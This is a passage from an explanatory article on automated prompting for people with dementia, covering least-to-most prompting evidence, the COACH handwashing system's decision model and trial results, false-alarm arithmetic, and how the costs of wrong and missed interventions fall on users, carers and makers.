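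The best method also seems to differ from person to person. *A systematic evaluation of prompt fading methods during conditional discrimination training* (2020) compared three methods with three autistic boys. One boy mastered the task with least-to-most prompting, another mastered it with a gradually lengthening delay, and the third did not master it with any of the methods. Given a choice, the two successful boys each preferred the method that had worked for them. *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment* summarises a study in which Seaver and Bourret tested combinations of prompts and procedures on an eight-step Lego task. The combination that worked best there also worked best when the participants learned to make trail mix or set a table. A short trial with the individual may therefore be a better guide than any general rule about the order of help.

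### How good is the evidence?

The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews research on teaching methods. Its report *System of Least Prompts* (2018) found 33 single-case studies of least-to-most prompting with children and students with intellectual disability, and no studies that compared groups. Seven of the 33 met the Clearinghouse's standards with reservations, and none met them without reservations. Those seven studies had 19 participants in total, aged 6 to 20.

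To rate a method on single-case evidence, the Clearinghouse requires at least five acceptable studies of the same broad kind of outcome, conducted by three separate research teams with at least 20 participants in total. The seven studies covered four kinds of outcome, including independent living skills, and none of the four had enough evidence. The Clearinghouse therefore drew no conclusion about whether the method works, even though teachers had used it for more than forty years.

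Other reviewers have been more generous. In 2010, the National Professional Development Center had already classed prompting as an evidence-based practice for autistic learners, based on five single-case studies of various prompting methods. One was the numeral study, whose results favoured time delay over least-to-most prompting. Shepley, Lane and Ault (2020) examined two independent reviews that reached different conclusions about the system of least prompts, although both used the Clearinghouse's single-case standards. So even agreed standards leave reviewers a good deal of room for judgement. In a 2026 review, the Institute of Education Sciences, which runs the Clearinghouse, accepted one more study with reservations, this one of three autistic preschoolers learning pretend play.

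### When the aim is to keep a skill

The comparison studies measured how quickly people learned something new. A man with dementia who has washed his hands all his life doesn't need to learn how, but he has lost his place in the task, or the sight of the soap no longer prompts the next movement. The aim is to keep him doing as much as he can, and he will probably need more help next year.

Hanniffy and Kelly (2025), in *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, argue that most-to-least prompting suits people who lack a skill, while least-to-most may be better for people who still have it. A further reason to think so is that most-to-least prompting, in which the helper gives less help on each occasion, works only if the person retains something from earlier ones. Least-to-most prompting starts again with the least help at every step, so it can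 work for someone who remembers nothing of yesterday's practice, and it adjusts to good and bad days. These arguments are sensible, but experiments with children building Lego models can't confirm them.

Carers often start with far too much help. In *Brief training to promote the use of less intrusive prompts*, Engelman, Altus and colleagues (2003) watched two nursing assistants dress three residents of a dementia unit. Before training, the assistants did nearly everything themselves. The researchers then gave them a short course in graduated prompting. *An Assistive Technology System that Provides Personalized Dressing Support* cites the study as evidence that such prompting can make people with dementia more independent in dressing. *An Innovative Simulator-Enhanced Training Program to Improve Dressing Assistance in Nursing Homes* refers to earlier research in which 75 per cent of residents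 whom staff usually dressed could do more for themselves when staff gave the right level of help. If that figure is close to typical, human carers also make many false interventions, and a prompter that is wrong half the time may compare less badly with them than expected.

Hanniffy and Kelly trained three care assistants at a respite centre for people with dementia. The assistants learned to give a verbal prompt, then add a gesture, then demonstrate, then guide the person physically, waiting three seconds before each increase in help. The researchers measured the percentage of steps on which each assistant followed the procedure.

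| Task | Average scores before training | Average scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone stand | 37 to 52 per cent | 80 to 83 per cent |
| Helping someone drink | 36 to 73 per cent | 83 to 92 per cent |
| Helping someone brush their teeth | 52 to 77 per cent | 94 to 100 per cent |

Two weeks later, the assistants still scored between 75 and 100 per cent. They also scored 90 to 100 per cent when they helped people eat, a task they had not been trained on, and 70 to 90 per cent when they helped people put on a jumper.

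These results show that care staff can learn the method quickly, but not that it helps residents, because Hanniffy and Kelly didn't record whether the residents became more independent. Another weakness is that a more able resident could raise an assistant's score, since assistants got credit for letting residents do steps without any prompt and worked with different residents on different days.

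Three seconds may be too short a wait before giving more help to many people with dementia. It is at the bottom of the range that the National Professional Development Center gives for children and young people, and the Center's advice to time the person and add a couple of seconds could easily produce a longer wait. A care assistant who moves up a level of help every three seconds may start guiding a man's hand while he is still working out what she said.

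The assistants also said that time was a problem. Hanniffy and Kelly argue that managers tend to praise care workers for getting through many tasks quickly, which discourages the workers from waiting while a resident does up his own buttons. Judging the right level of help also takes practice. In *Using an interactive video simulator to improve certified nursing assistants' dressing assistance*, Tsai, Kitch and colleagues (2018) gave nursing assistants a simulator for practising this judgement, but tested it with only nine pairs of assistants and residents.

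### Which prompts work for people with dementia

A machine can wait more easily than a care assistant can, because it has no other residents to help. But it needs prompts that people with dementia can follow, and the usual order of prompt levels does not reliably predict which ones they can follow.

Boyd, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Using simple technology to prompt multistep tasks in the home*, tested four kinds of prompt on a touchscreen with nine people who had mild to moderate dementia. Written and spoken prompts each worked better than pictures or video for a task with a card and an envelope, but not for using a CD player.

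*Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Harris, 2024) reports three larger comparisons, all with tablets in people's homes. In the first, 11 people with dementia, aged 58 to 82, sat at a table with ten familiar objects on it. The tablet prompted them to do one of five simple tasks, such as drinking some water or putting on something warm. Each prompt combined a written instruction, an icon or a photograph with a spoken instruction, a symbolic sound or no sound. Each person tried all nine combinations with all five tasks. Spoken instructions were the most useful, whatever was on the screen.

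A relative or other care partner judged whether each prompt had been useful, based on whether the person had done the task or come close. The partners could see and hear which prompt the tablet was giving, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings. They could also help the person, and Harris had independent coders watch the videos and record how much help the partners gave. The coders did not know which prompt the person had received.

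In the second experiment, the tablet split longer tasks into one, three or seven prompts. With more prompts, people generally did better and needed less help, although the best number varied between people and tasks. The usual hierarchy leaves out this way of giving more help, in which the helper keeps using words but asks for a smaller step instead of moving to a gesture.

The third experiment tested alerts to get people started and keep them going. More frequent alerts kept people at a task for longer, and a tone alone worked as well as a tone with a spoken instruction. So a sound may be enough to bring back someone's attention, though words seem to matter when they need to know what to do. People often still needed a care partner to get them started. Even people with severe dementia could respond to prompts on most trials, especially when the prompts combined sound and pictures, but Harris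 concludes that using such a system entirely alone may be difficult.

These experiments suggest that a picture or video does not always help more than speech. A prompter that adds a video when its spoken prompts fail, as COACH does, may be giving the person a more elaborate prompt that is no easier to follow. A designer would do better to find out which prompts work for each person and put those in order.

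A tablet also lacks the last level of the hierarchy, the controlling prompt. If words and gestures fail, a care assistant can take the man's hand and guide it to the soap. A tablet has only a screen and a loudspeaker, so when its last prompt fails, it must either call somebody who can help or let him leave the basin without using the soap.

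## How does an automatic prompter choose between watching, prompting and calling for help?

COACH can't take anyone's hand either. If its prompts fail, it has to call a carer, and if it calls too often, the carer gains little by leaving the room. An early version followed fixed rules about when to prompt. In 2005, Boger, Poupart and colleagues replaced those rules with a decision model in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*. The model compares whole sequences of pauses, prompts and calls, rather than settling one choice at a time as Horvitz's threshold does.

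### The parts of the model

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a way of choosing a series of actions when the true state of affairs is hidden and the effect of each action is uncertain. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes the version that six people used in the Toronto trial in summer 2007, and the table lists its parts.

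| Part | What it contains in COACH |
|---|---|
| State | The stage of the task, what the person is doing, whether he is aware of what he is doing, what kind of prompt he responds to, and his level of dementia |
| Observations | The positions of his hands and the towel, a signal that nothing has changed for a long time, and a report on the stage of the task after a carer's visit |
| Actions | Do nothing, give a brief prompt, give a detailed one, add a video, or call the carer |
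| Transition probabilities | How likely each action is to lead from one state to another |
| Reward | Points for clean hands, less a charge for each prompt or call |

The state is hidden, so the system keeps a probability for every possible state. It updates these probabilities, together called its belief, by Bayes' rule as observations come in. In the 2005 model, the designers assumed that the camera reports the right hand position 75 per cent of the time and each of five wrong positions 5 per cent of the time. If the system gives a probability of 50 per cent to the man's hands being at the soap and 10 per cent to each other position, and the camera then reports them at the towel, the probability of the towel rises to about 63 per cent and that of the soap falls to about 21 per cent.

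This works if the errors are random. *Speech-based prompting system to assist with activities of daily living*, by Murali Dharan, Alam and Mihailidis, reports that when another team ran COACH unsupervised, the hand tracker failed on darker skin and on people with rolled-up sleeves. Those failures recur for the same person, so further readings don't correct them. The paper's system replaces the camera with a voice that asks questions such as whether the tap is on, and keeps COACH's planning module. It identified completed steps with 97.5 per cent accuracy in a test with ten healthy adults, but their answers are much more reliable than those of many people with dementia.

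The system also has to allow for the effect of its own prompts. If a man moves his hands away from the tap unprompted, he has probably turned the water on. If he does so just after a prompt to use the soap, he may have abandoned the tap to obey. The model treats these cases differently, but it can still misjudge a prompt's effect. In the trial, one woman began turning on the water just as the prompt to do so started, and the system counted this as a response. Hoey and colleagues concede that the system may have attributed too much to its prompts.

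The last part is the policy, which assigns an action to every belief. The computer searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, weighting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The search took 42 hours for the trial version, but the designers only had to run it once, in advance.

Because the policy depends on the whole belief, it can treat the same lack of response differently in different people. In the 2005 model, suppose a woman has not responded for two time steps to a prompt to dry her hands. The policy repeats the prompt if she probably responds well to prompts, and waits if she is probably slow to respond. A simpler version without the responsiveness variable repeats the prompt in both cases, which risks annoying the slower person.

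### Putting a price on prompts

Boger and colleagues gave 300 points for finishing the handwash and 3 for reaching each step for the first time. They deducted 4 points for a general prompt, 5 for a moderately detailed one and 7 for a specific one. The points have no natural unit, so only their ratios matter. Finishing the handwash outweighs more than forty specific prompts, a judgement the man at the basin might not share.

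The researchers set the penalty for calling the carer at 1,000 points so that the model would never do it, not to estimate the value of a carer's time. They filmed an actor playing a person with dementia in 33 handwashing trials. In some, a carer with over 30 years' experience prompted him in her own way, and in others she read out the model's prompts word for word. Thirty other professional carers then rated six of the films without knowing that a computer had chosen some of the prompts. A call for a carer would have revealed this. With the penalty, even a call that gained the full 300 points for clean hands would have lost 700 overall, which is worse than doing nothing.

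The raters preferred the experienced carer's prompting on all five criteria, including timing and level of detail. They still gave the model the higher average rating in 28 of 150 comparisons, and none suspected that a computer was involved. A researcher had marked the position of the actor's hands throughout, so the test covered the choice of prompts but not the camera.

### Why start with a vague prompt?

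In this model, the system does not have to start with the least help. Suppose a specific prompt carries a penalty of 7 and works 80 per cent of the time on each try. It takes 1.25 prompts on average to succeed, for an average total penalty of 8.75.

The system could instead start with a general prompt, which carries a penalty of 4, and switch to specific prompts if it fails. If the general prompt works with probability g, the average penalty is 4 + (1 − g) × 8.75. This is less than the 8.75 for going straight to specific prompts only if g is more than 4 / 8.75, or about 46 per cent. If the general prompt works 60 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 7.50. If it works 30 per cent of the time, the average penalty is about 10.13, and the system should go straight to specific prompts.

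By the same reasoning, a moderate prompt with a penalty of 5 is worth adding between the two only if it works more than 57 per cent of the time when the general prompt has just failed. Whether least-to-most order is best therefore depends on the prompts' penalties and success rates for a particular person, and another person may do better with a different order.

The costs also reflect the designers' views about independence. In the version used in the trial, Hoey and colleagues gave specific prompts a higher cost because they make people feel less independent. Doubling the cost of a specific prompt in the example to 14 would lower the success rate a general prompt needs from 46 to 23 per cent, so more people would get the general prompt first.

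They also set a higher penalty for prompting someone who is aware of what he is doing, because he is more likely to manage alone and to notice that a machine is telling him how to wash his hands. If this doubled the penalty for every prompt, the choice between a general and a specific prompt would stay the same, but waiting would become more attractive than either. The penalty for calling the carer was higher if the person was aware or responsive, and a second prompt straight after the first carried an extra penalty.

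### When to stop prompting and call

The example assumes that a specific prompt is as likely to work on the tenth try as on the first. In practice, each failure is evidence that the next prompt will fail too. Suppose half of users respond to a specific prompt 80 per cent of the time, the other half respond only 30 per cent of the time, and the system doesn't know which group its user is in.

| Specific prompts ignored | Probability that he responds well | Chance that the next prompt works |
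|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 22% | 41% |
| 2 | 8% | 34% |

Suppose also that the carer can always get him to use the soap, and that a visit carries a penalty of 20. Another prompt carries a penalty of 7 and avoids the visit if it works, so it is worth trying only if it has more than a 7 / 20, or 35 per cent, chance of working. The system should therefore prompt him twice and then call the carer.

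In a similar sequence from the trial, a woman with moderate dementia rinsed her hands without soap and began to dry them. After 31 seconds, COACH gave her a brief prompt to use the soap, but she ignored it. COACH then skipped the detailed spoken prompt and played the video at 49 seconds. She ignored that too, and at about 70 seconds COACH called the carer, who pointed at the soap, and the woman used it. COACH could not point, and a pointing gesture might have made the carer's visit unnecessary.

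Some people hardly respond to prompts. *The Use of an Intelligent Prompting System for People with Dementia* describes an 84-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease who responded to only 6 per cent of 325 prompts from an earlier version of COACH. If specific prompts worked for her at that rate, the penalty for a carer's visit would have to exceed about 117 points before one more prompt was worth trying. The earlier version called the carer only after she had ignored the most specific prompt or gone backwards in the task too many times, and for some steps she often got five prompts or more.

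### How much does the POMDP add?

Hoey and colleagues compared their POMDP policy with simpler ones on simulated users. One of these used hand-set thresholds to prompt a user who was probably unaware, at the level of detail he was most likely to respond to, and to call the carer if he was probably unresponsive too. The POMDP policy averaged 4.8 and the threshold policy 4.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Doing nothing scored 0.5, and always calling the carer scored −105. The simulated users behaved exactly as the POMDP predicted, which real users won't. In the trial itself, the average score was about 3.7.

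So a designer who can't build a POMDP may lose little by using thresholds, provided the system estimates awareness and responsiveness well. Ignoring the uncertainty in those estimates is riskier. A policy that treated the most likely state as certain scored only 2.9. It prompted readily when waiting would have shown what the user was going to do, which helped some unaware users but bothered aware ones.

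### What the model leaves out

All these scores depend on a reward function that the designers wrote by hand. Boger and colleagues based theirs on brief interactions with carers, earlier trials and trying out many versions of the policy. They could estimate from video how often people respond to a prompt, but not how many points to deduct for giving one. Carers also found it hard to put numbers on such things, but they could often recognise a good policy, so the researchers planned to adjust the rewards in response to carers' criticisms of policies. Four years later, the reward function was still written by hand, and Hoey and colleagues called it a major challenge. They wanted to draw it from users as well as carers.

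*People, Sensors, Decisions*, by Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis, describes a trial of a rehabilitation robot for stroke patients that uses a similar POMDP. A therapist reviewed each of its decisions for one patient. She agreed with 94 per cent of its choices of target distance but only 43 per cent of its decisions to stop for a rest, because it stopped too often. The researchers say that raising a single penalty, the one for stopping, could fix this. That would bring the robot closer to the therapist's judgement, which may differ from the patient's.

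COACH's state also doesn't represent whether the person wants soap. If he ignores the prompts, the system can only treat him as unaware or unresponsive, and both favour calling for help. The reward for finishing the task is the same whether or not he wanted to finish it.

The model also assumes that help given today cannot reduce what he can do next month. It treats his level of dementia as fixed for the whole trial, and prompts can affect only his awareness and behaviour during the current wash. The extra penalty for a specific prompt reflects how it makes him feel at the time, and it doesn't increase with the number of prompts he has had. If constant prompting did erode his ability, the policy would not account for it.

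This was a choice rather than a limit of the method. *People, Sensors, Decisions* sets out a general framework in which a system's actions can change the user's ability, and the stroke robot's model includes how far the patient can reach and how fast he learns. Adding this to COACH would require estimating how much ability each kind of prompt preserves or erodes.

### Language models and smart glasses

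Newer prompters can understand speech and choose their own words, but how much they help may still depend on point values set by hand. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) designed a robot carer that uses the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o reads a description of the person's behaviour and judges whether he is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. A separate program, trained by trial and error, then decides whether to do nothing, encourage him, ask a leading question or tell him what to do, and GPT-4o puts the decision into words. The program earns 50 points when he finishes a step, minus 1 for encouragement, 3 for a question or 5 for an instruction.

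The program learned all this from a simulated patient, and its best policy was to ask a leading question even when the patient showed no difficulty. The simulation's assumptions largely explain this. Without help, the patient has at least a 30 per cent chance of becoming forgetful at each step and almost no chance of recovering, while a question or an instruction completely prevents new forgetfulness. Waiting therefore achieves very little. Real people often find their place again if someone gives them a moment, and a robot trained this way would interrupt them.

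Yuan and colleagues used a simulation because recordings of people with dementia doing everyday tasks are scarce. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, Wang and Yuan (2026) later had 14 dementia-care experts rate the realism of another simulated patient, turn by turn. Experts can catch implausible behaviour this way, but their ratings don't show how often a real person would have managed without the prompt.

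In March 2026, CrossSense, an assistant for smart glasses, won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia, which Alzheimer's Society helped to fund. The charity's *£1m Longitude Prize awarded to AI smart glasses companion* describes how the assistant's voice, Wispy, asks questions and talks the wearer through a step he can't remember, but gives no rule for when it should speak or stay silent. A University of Sussex team tested the glasses with 23 pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and their carer. According to Big Issue, the people with dementia correctly named 46 per cent of household items without the glasses, 82 per cent with them and 78 per cent an hour after taking them off. The study has not been peer reviewed, and according to Join Dementia Research, the session lasted two hours at most. People may have just remembered names they had recently heard, and naming household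 items doesn't show whether someone can complete a task such as making tea.

De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026), who evaluated the finalists for the prize's judges, say in *Innovation by Design* that it is still unclear whether these products will help people in everyday use. Another finalist, AUTONOMOUS, learns a person's habits from sensors and prompts them through a smartwatch. Dove, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Co‐creating CUE‐D* that the developers of CUE-D, a voice assistant that uses language models to give cues, were still recruiting 20 people with dementia in late 2025. The developers use their sessions to look for usability problems in tasks such as setting a reminder. In *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment*, Burch, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise asked whether people find the glasses acceptable and usable, which has to come before any test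 of when the glasses should prompt.

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises the clearer rules of two general assistants for smart glasses. Satori predicts the wearer's next step, holds its guidance until they finish the current one, then asks for confirmation before continuing. ProMemAssist weighs a message's importance against how much it would disturb what the wearer is holding in mind, then delivers it, saves it for later or drops it. Wearers can ignore its suggestions but can't tell it to make fewer.

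## What do wrong and missed interventions cost, and who bears the cost?

Setting a threshold or a reward function requires one figure for the harm of a wrong prompt and another for the harm of a missed one. COACH's designers chose theirs by hand. Checking such figures requires observing what happens to people after a machine prompts them wrongly or fails to prompt them when they are stuck, as Mihailidis and colleagues did in the Toronto trial of COACH.

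### Six people at a washbasin

The researchers recruited eight people. One left the trial because of ill health and another because her aggression worried the researchers. Five of the remaining six had moderate dementia, and the sixth, an 88-year-old woman, had severe dementia.

Each person was to wash their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, in four phases of ten washes. The phases alternated between washing without COACH and with it. Without COACH, a carer stayed and helped as she normally would. With COACH, she asked the person to wash their hands, then left and watched from the hallway. She came back only if COACH called her or she thought the person's well-being required it.

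| Participant | Steps done without the carer, no COACH | Steps done without the carer, COACH | Carer interactions per wash, no COACH | Carer interactions per wash, COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |

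With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed 11 per cent more of the five steps without the carer's help. They needed 61 per cent fewer interactions with her, or about one fewer per wash, according to the individual figures above. More than nine-tenths of that reduction came from the man of 81 and the woman of 92. Two of the other women had hardly needed the carer even without COACH. The paper's abstract gives the overall reduction as 60 per cent, and its table of group averages gives 66 per cent.

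The 89-year-old woman needed the carer almost as often as before. This is hard to reconcile with her perfect score for steps done without help, so the step counts may be less reliable than they look. The woman with severe dementia did more steps by herself, but this did not reduce the carer's work.

Practice alone can't explain the improvement, because the moderate group's average rose from 4.3 steps to 4.8 when COACH was introduced, fell to 4.5 when the researchers removed it, and rose to 5.0 when it returned. COACH's prompts also explain only part of the improvement. If every planned wash took place, the moderate group did about 46 more steps without the carer in the COACH phases than in the others, but completed only 25 steps in response to a correct prompt. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may have helped by waiting, because participants sometimes carried on after a pause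 longer than most carers would allow. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the carer's absence.

### What the mistakes did

COACH's mistakes were very unevenly spread over the task.

| Step | Correct prompts | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | False-alarm rate | Share of prompts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on water | 16 | 1 | 7 | 117 | 6% | 30% |
| Use soap | 62 | 11 | 107 | 69 | 61% | 63% |
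| Rinse | 15 | 1 | 18 | 87 | 17% | 55% |
| Turn off water | 48 | 3 | 18 | 60 | 23% | 27% |
| Use towel | 6 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 2% | 25% |
| All steps | 147 | 18 | 152 | 433 | 26% | 51% |

Of the 107 false prompts to use the soap, 59 came after the person had finished all five steps, usually while they were still drying their hands. The designers had made COACH's confidence that someone was done fade after several seconds, in case it was wrong and the person still needed help. People who dried their hands slowly therefore heard a voice telling them to start again. Without those 59 prompts, about 61 per cent of COACH's prompts would have been right instead of 49 per cent. Mihailidis and colleagues planned for the next version to stop prompting once it was sure enough that the hands were clean and dry, and then call the carer to fetch the person.

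False alarms irritated and confused some participants. Three of them told COACH that they had already done the step. People who were confused or frustrated were less likely to finish the task when correct prompts came later, so a false alarm could make later prompts less effective.

Participants acted on only 16 of the 152 false alarms. When they did, for example by putting soap on clean hands, they often had to repeat several steps, made more mistakes and usually needed the carer's help. The 81-year-old man followed both correct and incorrect prompts more readily than anyone else, so COACH was useful to him, but its mistakes also caused him more trouble.

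Misses caused less frustration than false alarms. However, the person usually couldn't finish the wash after a miss, even if COACH recovered and gave the right prompt, and COACH often had to call the carer. COACH made only 18 misses, so the two kinds of mistake could have brought the carer back about equally often, at most 18 times for the misses and at most 16 times for the false alarms that people acted on. The other 136 false alarms made no work for the carer and affected only the person washing.

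The size of that cost is uncertain. The researchers observed irritation but didn't measure it, and they thought that neither kind of mistake caused significant upset. Their two main outcomes, steps completed and interactions with the carer, don't count false prompts that somebody finds annoying and ignores, so a version of COACH that gave twice as many such prompts could have had the same results.

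Some prompts that the raters counted as correct were unwanted too. When COACH told the 89-year-old woman to use the soap, she often replied, "No thank you, I don't want to."

### Why rare needs produce false alarms

COACH wrongly prompted people to use the towel on only 2 per cent of the occasions when they didn't need a prompt. But a quarter of its towel prompts were false, because people hardly ever forgot to dry their hands. The less often people need help, the larger the share of interventions that are false, even if the detector is no worse.

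Suppose that someone needs help on 5 per cent of occasions. The system intervenes on 90 per cent of those occasions (its sensitivity) and does not intervene on 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). Over 2,000 occasions, the person needs help 100 times, and the system intervenes on 90 of them. It also intervenes on 190 of the 1,900 occasions when the person does not need help. Only 90 of its 280 interventions, or 32 per cent, are needed.

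| How often the person needs help | Share of interventions that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% of occasions | 90% |
| 22% (the rate of errors in the COACH trial) | 72% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

If the person needs help 5 per cent of the time, the detector would need a specificity of about 95 per cent for half of its interventions to be right, and about 99.5 per cent for nine in ten to be right. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. Car collisions are likewise so rare that only a small proportion of a good detector's warnings will precede one, according to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, which adds that drivers dislike false warnings.

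A prompter that does well in a care home may therefore do badly in the home of someone with mild dementia, who makes fewer mistakes. The 87-year-old woman in the COACH trial could already do all five steps, so COACH could do little except interrupt her. Her performance didn't suffer, which led Mihailidis and colleagues to suggest introducing such a device early, so that it could learn a person's habits before they needed much help. That may be sensible if the device mostly watches at first. If it prompts from the start, its prompts will be least accurate in the years when the person is most likely to notice the errors.

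### When people stop answering

Now suppose that the system calls a carer, and that missing a real need does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. By the threshold rule, the system should call whenever the probability of a need is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. When the probability is just above that threshold, there will be about 20 false alarms for each call that responds to a real need.

The overall ratio is better than this, because many calls are well above the threshold. In the usual signal detection model, the readings for "help needed" and "help not needed" form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under that model, the detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity already operates almost exactly at this threshold, and it gives about two false alarms for each true one.

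The rule assumes that the carer will answer the next call however many of the earlier ones were false. Experiments with alarms suggest that many people won't. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, answering roughly a quarter when a quarter were true. The rest mostly answered all or none.

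Matching, which means answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell the true alarms from the false ones. If 32 per cent of alarms are true and a miss is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, every alarm is worth answering. Someone who answers 32 per cent of them at random will miss most of the real needs.

The table compares the detector described above with the same detector at a stricter setting, where it calls only if the probability of a need is above about 43 per cent. Each unmet need adds 20 penalty points, each wasted trip adds 1, and an ignored false alarm adds none.

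| Over 2,000 occasions, 100 of them real needs | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 60 |
| Needs missed by the detector | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 190 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 32% | 76% |
| Total cost if the carer answers every alarm | 390 | 819 |
| Total cost if the carer matches | about 1,480 | about 1,100 |

If the carer answers every alarm, the sensitive setting is much better. If she answers only as often as alarms tend to be right, the strict setting is better, even though it misses four times as many needs. So a designer who sets the threshold by the harm from single mistakes can leave the person less safe by trying to catch more needs. Either setting is better than no alarm, which would lose 2,000 points if nobody noticed the needs in any other way.

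Real carers may do better than this, because they can often check before they decide. But checking takes time, and people may check even when they don't need to. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent and getting on with something else. False alarms would seem to weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance.

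Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without one. This meant 56 per cent of its alarms were true, slightly better than COACH's prompts. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

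After a true alarm, students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds to report the failure, and those whose alarm often missed failures took 0.37 seconds. Students whose alarm gave many false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. That was slower than students with no alarm, who noticed failures in 0.91 seconds on average. Checking did help the false-alarm group, who agreed with 93 per cent of true alarms and only 35 per cent of false ones, but they still detected failures less accurately than the students with no alarm.

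False alarms also weakened reliance. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But they did worse with the joystick during those silences than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses weakened only reliance. One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people who get many of them stop trusting the system altogether. However, the error rates were extreme, and other experiments have found that misses can weaken compliance too.

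If a carer in the next room reacts in the same way, she will doubt a system with many false alarms when it calls her and be unable to relax when it doesn't. The students were watching a gauge, so their reactions are only a rough guide to hers. She knows the person, can hear what is going on, and may feel that she has no right to ignore a call, in which case she may keep answering and lose sleep.

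People with moderate or severe dementia may not learn to distrust a prompter, because they may not remember its past mistakes. They may also find a false prompt hard to ignore when they hear it. COACH began each prompt with the participant's name, and participants usually looked up when they heard it, whether the prompt was right or wrong. Even healthy people find some warnings hard to ignore. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) found that students in a simulated production task kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, especially when the warning was part of the display they were reading.

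### Who pays for each mistake

A system's mistakes affect the user, the carer and the maker differently. The user gets an unwanted prompt or goes without help. The carer gets out of bed for nothing or finds out in the morning that something went wrong. A false alarm may do the maker no harm at first, but a missed emergency may bring a complaint or a lawsuit.

How often a system should call therefore depends on whose costs its designer counts. The figures here are made up and apply to a nighttime call to a relative.

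| Whose costs count | False call | Missed call | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Carer | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Maker | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| User and carer together | 5 | 25 | 17% |

A maker that considered only its own costs would set the system to call at the slightest suspicion, and could describe this as putting safety first. The relative who cares for the user might prefer a threshold of 44 per cent, or might unplug the device, which would then miss everything. Counting the harms to both of them gives a threshold of 17 per cent, but adding those harms together assumes that an hour of her sleep can be weighed against a risk to him. People who love each other often make that trade-off, though seldom with numbers, and these two may disagree about it.

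In the COACH trial, substitute decision-makers, who decide for people judged unable to do so themselves, gave written consent for the participants but did not bear most of the burden of wrong and missed interventions. The main benefit the researchers measured for carers was fewer interactions, but the trial doesn't show how much time this would save at home. The carer spent the COACH phases watching from the hallway, and Mihailidis and colleagues accept that a carer would still have to be in the house. They hope that she could do something else in the meantime, but she would have to trust that nothing was wrong whenever COACH didn't intervene, and it missed 11 per cent of errors.

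### Mistakes that someone can undo

A wrong guess does much less harm if somebody can correct it. A false prompt that the user ignores is over in seconds, and a light that comes on unnecessarily can be switched off. A man who obeys a false prompt and soaps his clean hands can rinse them, but he may need a carer's help. Whether a mistake is reversible therefore depends on the person as much as on the action, so designers shouldn't assume that users can undo what is easy to undo in a laboratory.

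Failing to act can also be hard to reverse. In the washbasin trial, a late prompt usually didn't make up for a missed one. COACH was slow to correct people who did the steps in the wrong order, and some completed several wrong steps before it prompted them. But the same delay let others resume after a pause without help. This suggests that a system should wait while a person is doing nothing, when little is getting worse, and correct them promptly once they begin a wrong step, as in least-to-most prompting.

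For more serious actions, a designer can lower the confidence threshold for acting by giving somebody a chance to cancel. Suppose a dispenser releases a tablet when it infers that a woman has missed her morning dose. If a missed dose does 2 points of harm and a double dose, which cannot be undone, does 30, the dispenser should release the tablet only when it is at least 94 per cent sure. If her daughter gets a message ten minutes beforehand and stops nine wrong releases in ten, the expected harm of a wrong guess falls to 3 points and the threshold falls to 60 per cent.

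This requires the daughter to check the proposed releases every morning. The lower threshold also means that more of them will be wrong, so her checks matter more than before. If she starts approving releases without looking, the harm from a wrong guess goes back to 30 points while the dispenser still uses the 60 per cent threshold.

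## Can too much help make people less able?

The harms discussed so far come from single mistakes, such as telling a man to soap hands he has just dried. But a system could prompt him correctly every time and still leave him less able after a few months, if he stops doing things he could have managed himself. A trial that scores each prompt as it happens, as the COACH trial did, would count every prompt as correct and miss the decline.

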